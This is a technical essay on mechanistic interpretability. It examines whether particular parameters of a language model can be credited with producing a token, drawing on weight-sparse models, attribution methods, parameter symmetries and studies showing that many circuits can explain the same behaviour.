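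3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the final position is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
4. The head writes the type to one channel of the stream, which raises the logit of the matching mark.

Suppose the detector gives the opening mark an attention score of 6 and each of 20 other tokens a score of 0. Softmax then gives the mark about 95% of the attention. If the classifier's value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, the head writes about 0.95 or −0.95, and the sign determines which closing mark the model gives the higher probability.

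Gao and colleagues count 12 nodes and nine edges. The steps they describe account for these totals if each neuron reads both embedding channels:

| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Weights leading into them |
|---|---|---|
| First MLP's reads of the single-quote and double-quote channels | 2 | 0 |
| Detector neuron and classifier neuron | 2 | 4 |
| First MLP's writes to channels 985 and 460 | 2 | 2 |
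| Layer 10's reads of the same two channels | 2 | 0 |
| Query, key and value channels | 3 | 2 |
| Head's write to the stream | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

The count of nine weights excludes the embedding entries for the opening marks, the unembedding entries for the closing marks, the biases (including whatever makes the query constant) and the entries in the table of token pairs. With them included, the list would still fit on one page, whereas VPD's set for "her" has 150 subcomponents, each containing thousands of numbers.

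The description is slightly simplified. Holding the query constant across all the training text raises the loss about 18% as much as setting it to zero, so the query must carry some information on other text. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that someone could have found the circuit by following the weights alone, without pruning for a task.

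### Reading other weights

Gao and colleagues also tested a prediction based on the circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens, and a second head uses a high average to identify a nested list. If two open brackets count as 1 each, the average is 0.2 after ten tokens but 0.05 after forty, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake. The explanation evidently described something real about the model, since it predicted failures on prompts that nobody had used to find it.

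This circuit is much harder to trace from the weights alone, though. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the 59 attention channels and neurons that the simplified account omits have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to interpret because they looked simple, and interpreting each one took a researcher about a day.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ran a broader test in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed single MLP weights, looked at where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when each weight matters. They then removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply recovered no more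 than 25%.

On new text, about 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from a sparse model trained by Gao and colleagues reliably passed, compared with about 10% in a second sparse model, 1.5% in a dense model of the same design and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. One weight that passed matters when the current token is "import" or "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and separate rules describe when each one matters. Some rules cover one-digit numbers, and others cover two- or three-digit numbers.

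Sparse training helps, but roughly 85% of the nonzero weights in the better model still have no reliable short description. Some probably failed because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and couldn't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". The rules that pass describe only when a weight matters, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that this falls short of explaining what the weight computes.

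### Small circuits that mislead

The small circuits may come more from the pruning than from the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main result on two of three English tasks and found a weaker version on the third. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, where the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough to get the right word with a probability above 95%, compared with about ten for choosing "he" or "she". Training should not have taught the model the nonsense task, so the pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

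Some circuits for the real tasks were misleading too. In one, the original model's attention head attended to the name, while the pruned version attended equally to every token and relied on value channels that responded only to names. In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with a pronoun referring to the first person named. All the examples used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero.

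Drori set removed nodes to zero because this produced smaller circuits, and says that replacing them with their averages might have been more faithful, though the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" would have needed around 100 more nodes. But averages are also a fairly weak test. Gao and colleagues found it much harder to get small circuits when they replaced removed nodes with the nodes' values on real text. The same problem led to VPD's adversary. Drori concludes that the pruning is at fault and that sparse training may still be promising. That seems fair, because a zero weight can't contribute however the rest are pruned. But the length of the list of weights involved remains uncertain, even in a model designed to make it short.

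### The cost of readable weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference comes from hardware. An H100 chip's fastest circuits multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into blocks. Those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the chip's other circuits perform only about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but think sparse models can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones.

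There is also a tradeoff between readability and capability. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Training on more text improves the predictions but generally makes the circuits larger. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, which is the main reason for optimism about larger models. But so far, Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

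### Explaining a different model

The main objection is that nobody uses these models. The nine weights of another network don't directly explain why a commercial model produced a token. Transcoders face a similar objection, but a transcoder is at least trained to imitate a particular model. A sparse model trained from scratch may share only training data with the model someone wants to explain. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the same project, calls the need for special training a downside that the project's developers accept because it makes the circuits so clean.

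One reply is that sparse and dense models may learn similar algorithms. The bracket error supports this, since it appeared in both. Both kinds of model also predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points do. These similarities are suggestive, but two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

Gao and colleagues also tried to link sparse and dense models directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that translates dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that translates them back. They trained the system to translate accurately and to reproduce the dense model's usual predictions in mixed runs, where one model runs the blocks up to some point and the other runs the rest from the translated activations.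 A four-layer model has eight blocks and so 256 possible combinations of sparse and dense blocks, but training covers only those with a single switch between models.

They tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they picked a channel that encoded whether a quotation mark was single or double, and calculated how its value would change if a double quote became a single one. They translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations, which sharply raised its probability of closing with a single quote. A similar change made the dense model treat "return True" more like "while True", which should end with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

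These results suggest that the two models represent the type of quotation mark in related ways. They don't identify the dense weights that compute it, because the bridge connects activations and the researchers chose the channels by hand. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, give some idea of how sparse and dense weights might be related. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy a layer of 8,192 neurons, of which only eight were active at a time. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original ones, and its weights partly resembled a weighted average of theirs. If ordinary models are compressed in a similar way, each dense weight takes part in many computations, and a short list of weights in a sparse model corresponds to a longer list in the dense one. However, the experiment compressed a sparse layer into a dense one, so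 it can't show that ordinary training has the same result. Ordinary neurons may also take part in fewer computations than this suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

### Work on larger models

Follow-up work in 2026 doesn't appear to have applied weight-sparse training to much larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives tens of millions of nonzero parameters as the point beyond which models are hard to keep readable. Researchers working with larger models have made something other than the weights sparse.

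In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters in which only a few features can pass into each MLP at a time. They estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as for a dense model of similar ability. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an existing model with 7 billion parameters until its attention heads used only 0.44% of their possible connections between tokens, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across their experiments, circuits for particular tasks needed up to 100 times fewer connections between components. This method comes much closer to explaining a model that people use, although fine-tuning still changes the model.

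The list of weights is still long, even in a small model. In the one Korznikov and colleagues studied, a median of 12 neurons could reproduce a single prediction, but each neuron has 256 read weights and 256 write weights. Twelve neurons therefore involve 6,144 weights, before counting any in the attention layers.

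## Can a weight's part be separated from the activation's part?

Counting 6,144 weights in twelve neurons shows how many weights took part in a prediction, but not how much they contributed to it. A weight has an effect only when it multiplies an activation. In the four-unit network, unit 1 adds 6 to the margin because its write weight is 3 and its activation is 2. Doubling either number would double the contribution, and setting either to zero would remove it. Nothing in the network determines how much of the 6 is due to the weight and how much to the activation.

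### Causes that multiply

People who study heredity faced the same problem when they asked how much of a person's height comes from genes and how much from the environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), Lewontin argues that the question has no answer when causes interact. If two men lay bricks for a wall, one can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks, but if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of brick. Lewontin thinks it even more absurd to divide a plant's height between fertiliser and water. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) describes this part of the argument as widely accepted, saying that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit in a single case.

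Some joint effects can be divided, though. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) starts from a particle that accelerates under both gravity and electricity. Classical physics lets us ask which contributed more, because one law gives the gravitational force from the mass, another gives the electrical force from the charge, and the two forces add. In the four-unit network, the units' contributions of 6, 4, −8 and 0 add up to the margin, so it makes sense to say that unit 1 contributed more than unit 2. Within a unit, the weight and the activation multiply, so it doesn't make sense to ask which of them contributed more.

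It is sometimes possible to divide a difference between two cases even when the total can't be divided. Suppose the activation reaching unit 1's write weight rises from 2 to 3 while the weight stays at 3. The contribution rises from 6 to 9, and the whole increase is due to the activation because nothing else changed. If the weight also rises, from 3 to 4, the contribution goes from 6 to 12:

increase = 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 6

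Changing only the activation adds 3, and changing only the weight adds 2. The remaining 1 arises only because both changed. Shapley values would assign half of it to each, but that split is a convention.

Geneticists often ask instead how much of the variation in a whole population comes from each cause. Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question with a different one, whose answer depends on the population. We can reproduce the objection with unit 1 by running two models on the same two inputs. The models differ only in unit 1's write weight, which is 3 in one and 1 in the other.

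| Inputs | Contributions, weight 3 | Contributions, weight 1 | Variance from the weight | Variance from the input | Variance from the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 2 | 1 (17%) | 4 (67%) | 1 (17%) |
| 9 and 11 | 27 and 33 | 9 and 11 | 100 (95%) | 4 (4%) | 1 (1%) |

The weights are the same in both rows and the inputs are equally far apart, but the weight's share of the variance rises from 17% to 95%. The method is even less useful for a single trained model. Its weights are the same on every prompt, so differences between prompts account for all the variation in its outputs, even though the weights still matter. Lewontin makes the same point about genes, whose share of the variance may be small simply because everyone in the population carries the same versions of the important ones.

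### Following the activation back to the input

Tracing an activation back to its source does not separate its part from the weight's. Unit 1's activation of 2 is the incoming 2 times a read weight of 1, so the contribution of 6 is 2 × 1 × 3. In a full transformer, earlier weights and activations also produced the incoming activation, and one can follow these products back to the embedding, which is a row of parameters. The prompt determines only which rows the model looks up and in what order, so by this method almost every number in the calculation comes from the weights.

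An exact account can also assign the four-unit network's whole margin of 2 to the input, because with the weights fixed, the margin on any positive input equals that input. If the input is fixed and the weights are scaled up from zero, an equally exact account assigns the whole margin to the weights. A third account scales the input, the read weights and the write weights together by a factor t. The margin is then 2t³, and integrated gradients gives each of the three a share of 2/3, which is the uninformative even split between layers with the input counted as an extra layer. All three accounts add up to the correct margin, but they give the input shares of 2, 0 and 2/3.

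### Turning context into a change of weights

It is also possible to move the line between weights and activations. Suppose a token has the vector x, and attention adds a vector d that carries information from the earlier text. The MLP's first matrix W then multiplies the sum. The aim is to find a changed matrix, W + D, that gives the same result without the added vector:

(W + D)x = W(x + d)

Subtracting Wx from both sides leaves Dx = Wd. One solution is

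D = W d xᵀ / |x|²

because xᵀx equals |x|², which cancels the denominator when D multiplies x. The formula works for any x except zero. For example, let W have rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), with x = (1, 2) and d = (0, 5). Then Wd = (5, 15) and |x|² = 5, so D has rows (1, 2) and (3, 6).

| | Rows of the matrix | Vector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, with context | (2, 1) and (0, 3) | (1, 7) | (9, 21) |
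| Changed weights, without context | (3, 3) and (3, 9) | (1, 2) | (9, 21) |

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. There, x is the attention layer's output at a token when some or all of the context is missing, and d is the change in that output when the missing text is included. The model never computes d, so finding it takes a second run without that text. In a block with residual connections, the equivalent change also includes a vector added to the block's output, because some of the context's effect bypasses the MLP. Dherin and colleagues checked the equivalence on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression problems. The output with the changed weights and no context matched the original model's output with the context to about 10⁻⁶.

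Many other weight changes would work. The matrix with rows (5, 0) and (15, 0) also turns (1, 2) into (5, 15), but its squared entries sum to 250, compared with 50 for D. Dherin and colleagues prove that D is the only solution with the smallest sum. Its sum is smallest because D maps vectors perpendicular to x to zero, and any effect on those vectors would add to the sum without helping to match the result.

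A developer could make a change like this. Dherin and colleagues point out that explicit edits of a similar rank-one form can alter facts stored in a language model. If someone saved W + D as the new weights, this layer would still output (9, 21) for the same token, but information that the original model took from the prompt would now come from the parameters. We therefore can't tell from the output alone how much came from the context and how much from the weights.

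The equivalence is less informative about how the original model works. As Dherin and colleagues explain, the hardware never performs the second computation, and the identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained model, so it can't show what a trained model has learned. They also show that the weight changes, as context tokens arrive one by one, can be written as gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this is true of any sequence of additive updates. The better evidence comes from comparing the implicit changes with real fine-tuning on the same regression examples. Both reduced the error in similar ways, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. It isn't clear that this carries over to language. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory and again finds a rank-one change,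 but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

There is still a good reason to keep the usual boundary: each token needs its own D, whereas W stays the same for every token. If the next token's vector is (2, −1), multiplying it by the current token's D gives (0, 0), so the changed weights give the same result as the original weights with no context. Dherin and colleagues tried to replace the separate changes with one fixed change, fitted to up to 100 tokens on a single-layer regression model. The fixed change worked better on new tokens as the sample grew, but it remained an approximation.

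So D isn't a parameter in the ordinary sense, and it shouldn't be on a list of the parameters that produced a token. But leaving it off doesn't divide the result of (9, 21) between W and the context. The formula for D suggests why no such division is available, since the context's contribution, Wd, already contains the weights.

### One matrix for the whole model

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, goes in the opposite direction. Instead of moving part of the input into one layer's weights, Golden combines all the layers into a single matrix for each input token:

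y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + J_k x_k

Here x₀ to x_k are the embeddings of the input tokens, and y is the final vector that the model compares with the unembedding rows. To obtain the matrices, Golden fixes the attention proportions, the normalisation divisors and part of each MLP unit's nonlinear function at their values from the run. Part of the nonlinear function can be fixed because many of these functions multiply their input by a factor. The Swish function outputs x × sigmoid(x), so an input of 2 gives 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, and Golden treats the 0.88 as a constant.

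The method covers several families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum typically reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. The matrices were also simpler than their size suggests. For example, Llama 3.2 3B continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". Each of its matrices for this prompt has 3,072 rows and columns, but a few directions account for most of what the matrix does. The leading output directions correspond to possible next tokens, such as "most" and "one", and many of the leading input directions correspond to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin".

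This may be a useful summary of a prediction, but it doesn't explain the prediction in terms of weights. The matrices are nearly exact only for the input they came from, and Golden reports that they would be extremely different even for a nearby input. For example, a Swish unit that received 1 instead of 2 would need a factor of 0.73 instead of 0.88. The matrices also aren't the only exact linear description of the run. A GELU unit that receives 1 outputs 0.84, which we can write as 0.84 times the input or, as Oh and Schuler do, as 1.08 times the input minus 0.24. These two expressions attribute different amounts of the same output to the input.

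The four-unit network illustrates what the matrix leaves out. On an input of 2, the network reduces to the number 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the margin is 1 × 2 = 2. On an input of −2, only unit 4 is active, so the number is −5 and the margin is −5 × −2 = 10. Someone who knew only that the number was 1 couldn't tell that unit 3 works against A or that unit 4 exists. The earlier two-unit replacement gives the same numbers with different weights.

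In a transformer, this loss affects all the weights that determine how the model processes the input rather than what it passes on. Query and key weights affect the output only through the attention proportions, which the method treats as constants. It also treats the factors of 0.88 and 0.73 as constants. Earlier weights and activations jointly determined them, but they appear in the final matrix as if they were fixed properties of the model.

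Golden's steering trials confirm that the matrices contain information from the prompt used to calculate them. Golden calculated matrices from a phrase such as "The Golden Gate", multiplied the embeddings of a new prompt by them, and mixed the result into the activations of an intermediate layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. These were only pilot results, but there would be no reason to expect a matrix made of weights alone to steer the model towards that bridge.

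### Varying one factor at a time

Lewontin's alternative to dividing credit is the norm of reaction, a table of the outcomes for every combination of genes and environment. The equivalent for a network gives the output for every combination of weights and input. A small part of the table for the four-unit network looks like this:

| Input | Margin, full network | Margin, unit 1 removed | Margin, unit 4 removed |
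|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| −2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Entries in the same row have the same input but different weights. On an input of 2, removing unit 1 lowers the margin by 6 and removing unit 4 doesn't change it. On an input of −2, removing unit 4 lowers the margin by 10 and removing unit 1 doesn't change it. Entries in the same column have the same weights but different inputs. Changing the input from 2 to −2 raises the margin by 8 in the full network and by 14 without unit 1, but lowers it by 2 without unit 4.

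Each of these comparisons has a definite answer, and none requires dividing an entry between the weights and the input. Methods that remove weights compare entries along a row, and methods that test which words of the prompt mattered compare them down a column. Their results can't be added together, because changing either the weights or the prompt may remove the whole effect. Lewontin warns against a related mistake in medicine. Even if genes account for all the variation of a trait in some population, a simple change of environment could still alter the trait completely. Similarly, showing that a token depends on certain weights doesn't mean that editing them is the only way to prevent it, since a different prompt might also do so.

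### Response and need

VPD uses separate measures for how strongly a subcomponent responds to an input and whether the output needs it. Causal importance estimates need. For response, Bushnaq and colleagues use what they call the subcomponent activation:

response = |U_c| × (V_c · φ)

Here φ is the vector of activations entering the matrix, V_c is the subcomponent's read direction and |U_c| is the length of its write direction. The measure is local, since it depends on one matrix and its input but not on later computation. It is also a product of weights and activations, so it doesn't isolate the weights' contribution.

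If the response is zero, removing the subcomponent changes nothing, at least while the rest of the model is intact. But a strong response doesn't mean the output depends on the subcomponent, because later parts of the model may suppress the effect. Bushnaq and colleagues expect this to be common in models with superposition, where more subcomponents respond to an input than matter for the output.

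The query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems", described earlier, can respond strongly without being important. This happens in "the challenge is enormous", but the subcomponent is important in "there was a risk", where the key of "there" matches the query.

Bushnaq and colleagues found prompts where a verb late in the text attended to a grammatically unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Whether a query weight is necessary at one word can therefore depend on a word in another sentence, even if the subcomponent's response to the verb stays the same.

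### Fixed and input-dependent interaction strength

Attention scores allow a cleaner separation. Each score is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents, apart from whatever the decomposition fails to capture. One pair contributes

(φ_t · V_q) × (U_qᵀ R U_k) × (V_k · φ_s)

where φ_t is the normalised stream at the current position and φ_s is the stream at the position it may attend to. The first factor is how strongly the query subcomponent reads the current position, and the last is how strongly the key subcomponent reads the other one. R is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two positions. The middle factor therefore depends on the weights and the distance, but not on what the text says.

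Bushnaq and colleagues call the whole product the data-dependent interaction strength. Their static interaction strength is the middle factor with a few adjustments. Suppose the middle factor is 0.5 and the query subcomponent's reading on "is" is 3. After "it", the key subcomponent's reading might be 4, so the pair would add 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 to the attention score. After "he", the key reading might be only 0.1, so the pair would add 0.15, even though the middle factor is still 0.5.

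Real examples also show why both measures are needed. The query subcomponent that helps direct attention to recent tokens is important at nearly every position. It also interacts with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, line breaks and common words such as "the" and "and". This interaction directs attention back to earlier boundaries in the text and is strongest at longer distances. But the key subcomponent is important on only 16% of tokens. The fixed strength shows that the model can make this connection, but the input-dependent strength is needed to tell whether it did so on a particular prompt.

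Even the fixed strength isn't completely independent of the data. Reversing both the read and write directions of a subcomponent leaves its matrix unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. But it changes the sign of the middle factor, so you can't tell from that factor alone whether a pair normally raises or lowers attention. Bushnaq and colleagues determine the sign from each subcomponent's average reading on tokens where it is important, which they admit is cheating slightly. They also multiply by the lengths of the read directions, since doubling a write direction and halving the read direction would otherwise change the measure without changing the weights. These adjustments are reasonable, and the resulting number describes the weights much more directly than any share of a logit does.

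### What remains of the four views

Shares of an output are meaningful for heads, MLP units and other parts whose effects add up in a given run, but a share assigned to one weight describes the weight and its activation together. Comparing a trained model with a baseline on the same input gives a definite total effect for the change in weights, although dividing that total among weights that multiply each other still requires a convention.

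A feature graph can avoid dividing credit between the fixed weight and the source feature's activation by reporting both for each link. If the graph shows only their product, a strong link could mean a large weight or an unusually active feature. Describing a weight by the features it reads and writes, as ASPD does, also avoids dividing credit, but it shows what the weight generally does instead of what it did for one token.

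In a model trained to have few nonzero weights, one can rule out most weights without looking at activations, because a weight of zero contributes nothing on any input. The remaining weights still have to be tested on the particular input.

The idea of a smallest sufficient set is least affected by this problem, because it doesn't require dividing a product between the weight and the activation. It holds the input fixed and identifies the weights the output needs. It can therefore show that the model needed certain weights given this prompt, but not that those weights, rather than the prompt, produced the token. In the four-unit network, output A needs units 1 and 2 when the input is 2, but only unit 4 when the input is −2.

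## Is there one correct set of parameters?

Listing the weights that an output needs tells us which parameters produced it only if there is one such list. A sceptic can argue that many lists are equally good, and that a method which reports one of them has chosen it arbitrarily. The argument starts from the fact that models with different weights can give exactly the same outputs. The argument is stronger for a single model with fixed weights, because many different parts of that model can pass the same test.

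### Different weights, same outputs

Only averaging, which is linear, separates a head's value matrix W_V from its output matrix W_O. One can therefore multiply the value matrix by any invertible matrix S, multiply the output matrix by the inverse of S, and get the same result:

(W_O S⁻¹)(S W_V) = W_O W_V

For example, suppose a head attends only to a position where the stream is (2, 1), and the first entry of its output is the head's contribution to the margin. Let S have rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). Its inverse then has rows (1, 0) and (−2, 1).

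| | Original head | Rewritten head |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the value matrix | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (3, 1) |
| Rows of the output matrix | (2, 1) and (0, 1) | (0, 1) and (−2, 1) |
| Rows of their product | (3, 1) and (1, 1) | (3, 1) and (1, 1) |
| Value vector | (2, 3) | (2, 7) |
| First value dimension's contribution | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 × 2 = 0 |
| Second value dimension's contribution | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 7 = 7 |
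| Contribution to the margin | 7 | 7 |

The two heads give the same output for every input, but the first value dimension contributes 4 in the original head and 0 in the rewritten one. Ablation doesn't resolve this difference, because deleting that dimension lowers the original head's contribution from 7 to 3 but leaves the rewritten head's at 7.

Real heads have far more of this freedom. In the four-layer model decomposed with VPD, value vectors have 128 entries, so S contains 16,384 numbers that can be chosen almost freely, one for every twelve weights in the head's value and output matrices. Query and key matrices have a similar freedom, but in models that rotate queries and keys according to distance, S must commute with the rotations. Whole heads can also swap places because the model adds up their outputs, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026)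 explains.

 

A sound explanation should give the same answer for both versions, because the model's behaviour doesn't depend on which one training happened to produce. Even if the question is about the numbers actually stored in the model, a share for one value dimension partly describes an accident of training. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product of the value and output matrices can be identified from what the head does. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, in layers where several heads share keys and values, any two versions that compute the same function must have the same products if the matrices have full rank and the heads are distinct.

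The change also preserves the head's total contribution and the directions it reads from the stream and writes back to it. Each rank-one subcomponent has a counterpart in the rewritten matrix. If the value matrix is a sum of pieces U_c V_cᵀ, the rewritten matrix is the sum of (S U_c)V_cᵀ, with the same read directions. Applying the same masks to both versions gives the same outputs, so a sufficient set for one corresponds to a sufficient set for the other.

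### Where neurons fix the basis

The same rewriting fails in an MLP because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately. Suppose two ReLU units receive 2 and −1, so they output 2 and 0. If we first mix their inputs with S, we get 2 and 3. ReLU leaves both values unchanged, so applying the inverse of S gives 2 and −1 instead of 2 and 0.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the remaining ways to change the weights without changing the network's output. Units can swap places if their weights move with them. A ReLU unit's read weights can double while its write weights halve, and a tanh unit's weights can all change sign. None of these changes mixes one unit with another, so the architecture makes neurons a preferred basis, a set of coordinates that doesn't depend on the analyst. An explanation can therefore legitimately name a neuron,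 but the neuron isn't necessarily meaningful, since superposition can still spread several concepts over it.

Some freedom to change parameters without changing the output depends on the particular weights. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the example of a ReLU unit that never activates, so its write weights could take any value. Unit 4 of the four-unit network would be like this if the network's input were never negative. The paper also lists a freedom that holds whatever the weights are. Adding one fixed vector to every key shifts all of a query's scores equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. GPT-2 small's 9,216 key biases do this, so they can't have helped to produce any token.

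Symmetries are therefore a good argument against explanations in terms of single attention weights, but much can still be explained. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, if two models have the same behaviour, an invertible linear map plus a constant shift converts one model's final-layer activations into the other's.

### Counting the explanations of one small network

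A network with fixed weights can still have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every subnetwork, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. They then looked for consistent ways to read the neurons in each subnetwork as logic gates and found an average of 536 per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total.

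They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. To test a match, they set those neurons to their values from a different input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, up to about four gates. Having to fit a great many tasks into the same weights might also lower the number for language models. But Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

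The counts overstate the problem somewhat, because adding dispensable connections to a working circuit produces another circuit that counts separately. Even so, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit doesn't single out one explanation. The plain deletion test that unit 1 alone passes in the four-unit network is also less strict than swapping in values from other inputs.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

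In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, so the correct next word was the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and repeated each condition three times with new words.

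They found the circuits with ACDC, an automatic method that goes through the connections between heads and MLPs. It replaces the signal on each connection with the signal from a scrambled prompt and removes the connection if the output barely changes. This gave 75 circuits. The table shows the overlap between pairs of circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

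| | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, same band | 0.795 | 0.589 | 0.446 | 0.478 | 0.385 |
| Overlap, different bands | 0.763 | 0.557 | 0.430 | 0.465 | 0.366 |
| Benefit carried over to other bands | 81% | 93% | 96% | 94% | 97% |

Most of the variation has little to do with word frequency. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of connections recurred in all three circuits for the same band, yet each circuit worked almost equally well on prompts from the other repetitions. The last row of the table shows the effect of taking the connections common to all conditions and adding those that ACDC selected for only one band. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands nearly as much as on the band they were selected for.

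Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits carry out one computation and that ACDC picks among interchangeable routes. Two further tests support this. In the four larger models, they replaced the activations for a prompt from one band with those for a prompt from another, and the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. They also trained small transformers to use two separate mechanisms, one for copying and one for recalling memorised pairs. In those models, the same procedure found circuits that did not transfer, so it can detect a real difference in mechanism.

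The circuits aren't perfectly interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common ones, but those found on common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. That is plausible, but it means some of the smaller circuits leave out something needed for rarer words.

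### Choices made by the analyst

Word frequency is only one source of variation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on the earlier task with Mary and John. The study varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including the discovery method, what replaces a removed signal, how to score a circuit and how much error to accept. Every option came from published work.

Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominated and how many components were involved. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, was that many components were involved, mainly in early layers. The next, from 28%, was that a few components were involved, mainly in late layers. The scoring metric affected the statements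 most, but even when Mahale fixed it, they differed 59.4% of the time.

The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. This is partly because the circuits varied in size, from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 that lies entirely inside a circuit of 10,000 has an overlap of only 0.1%, and pairs of those two sizes make up about 18% of all comparisons. To address this, Mahale also compares circuits of equal size. Among these, statements about the dominant layers alone differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the methods do detect some structure, but analysts who make reasonable choices can still disagree about where in the model it is.

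### Do the two results conflict?

Mahale presents the circuits as a counterexample to the idea that discovery methods sample from a set of equivalent circuits. Any two of them agreed on whether an example was right or wrong 60% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.015:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale takes the value as evidence that the circuits are functionally unrelated.

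But kappa was also low in the Pythia models. For the four larger ones, Bayat Makou and colleagues report raw agreement of 78 to 93%, with kappa near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. If two circuits are each right on 95% of examples, they agree 90.5% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so kappa depends almost entirely on whether they make the same few mistakes. A value near zero means the mistakes are scattered, and that is compatible with both circuits usually succeeding in the same way. Oddly, kappa was lower for circuits from the same band than for circuits from different bands. Each repetition had its own test prompts, so the circuits may not have been compared on the same examples.

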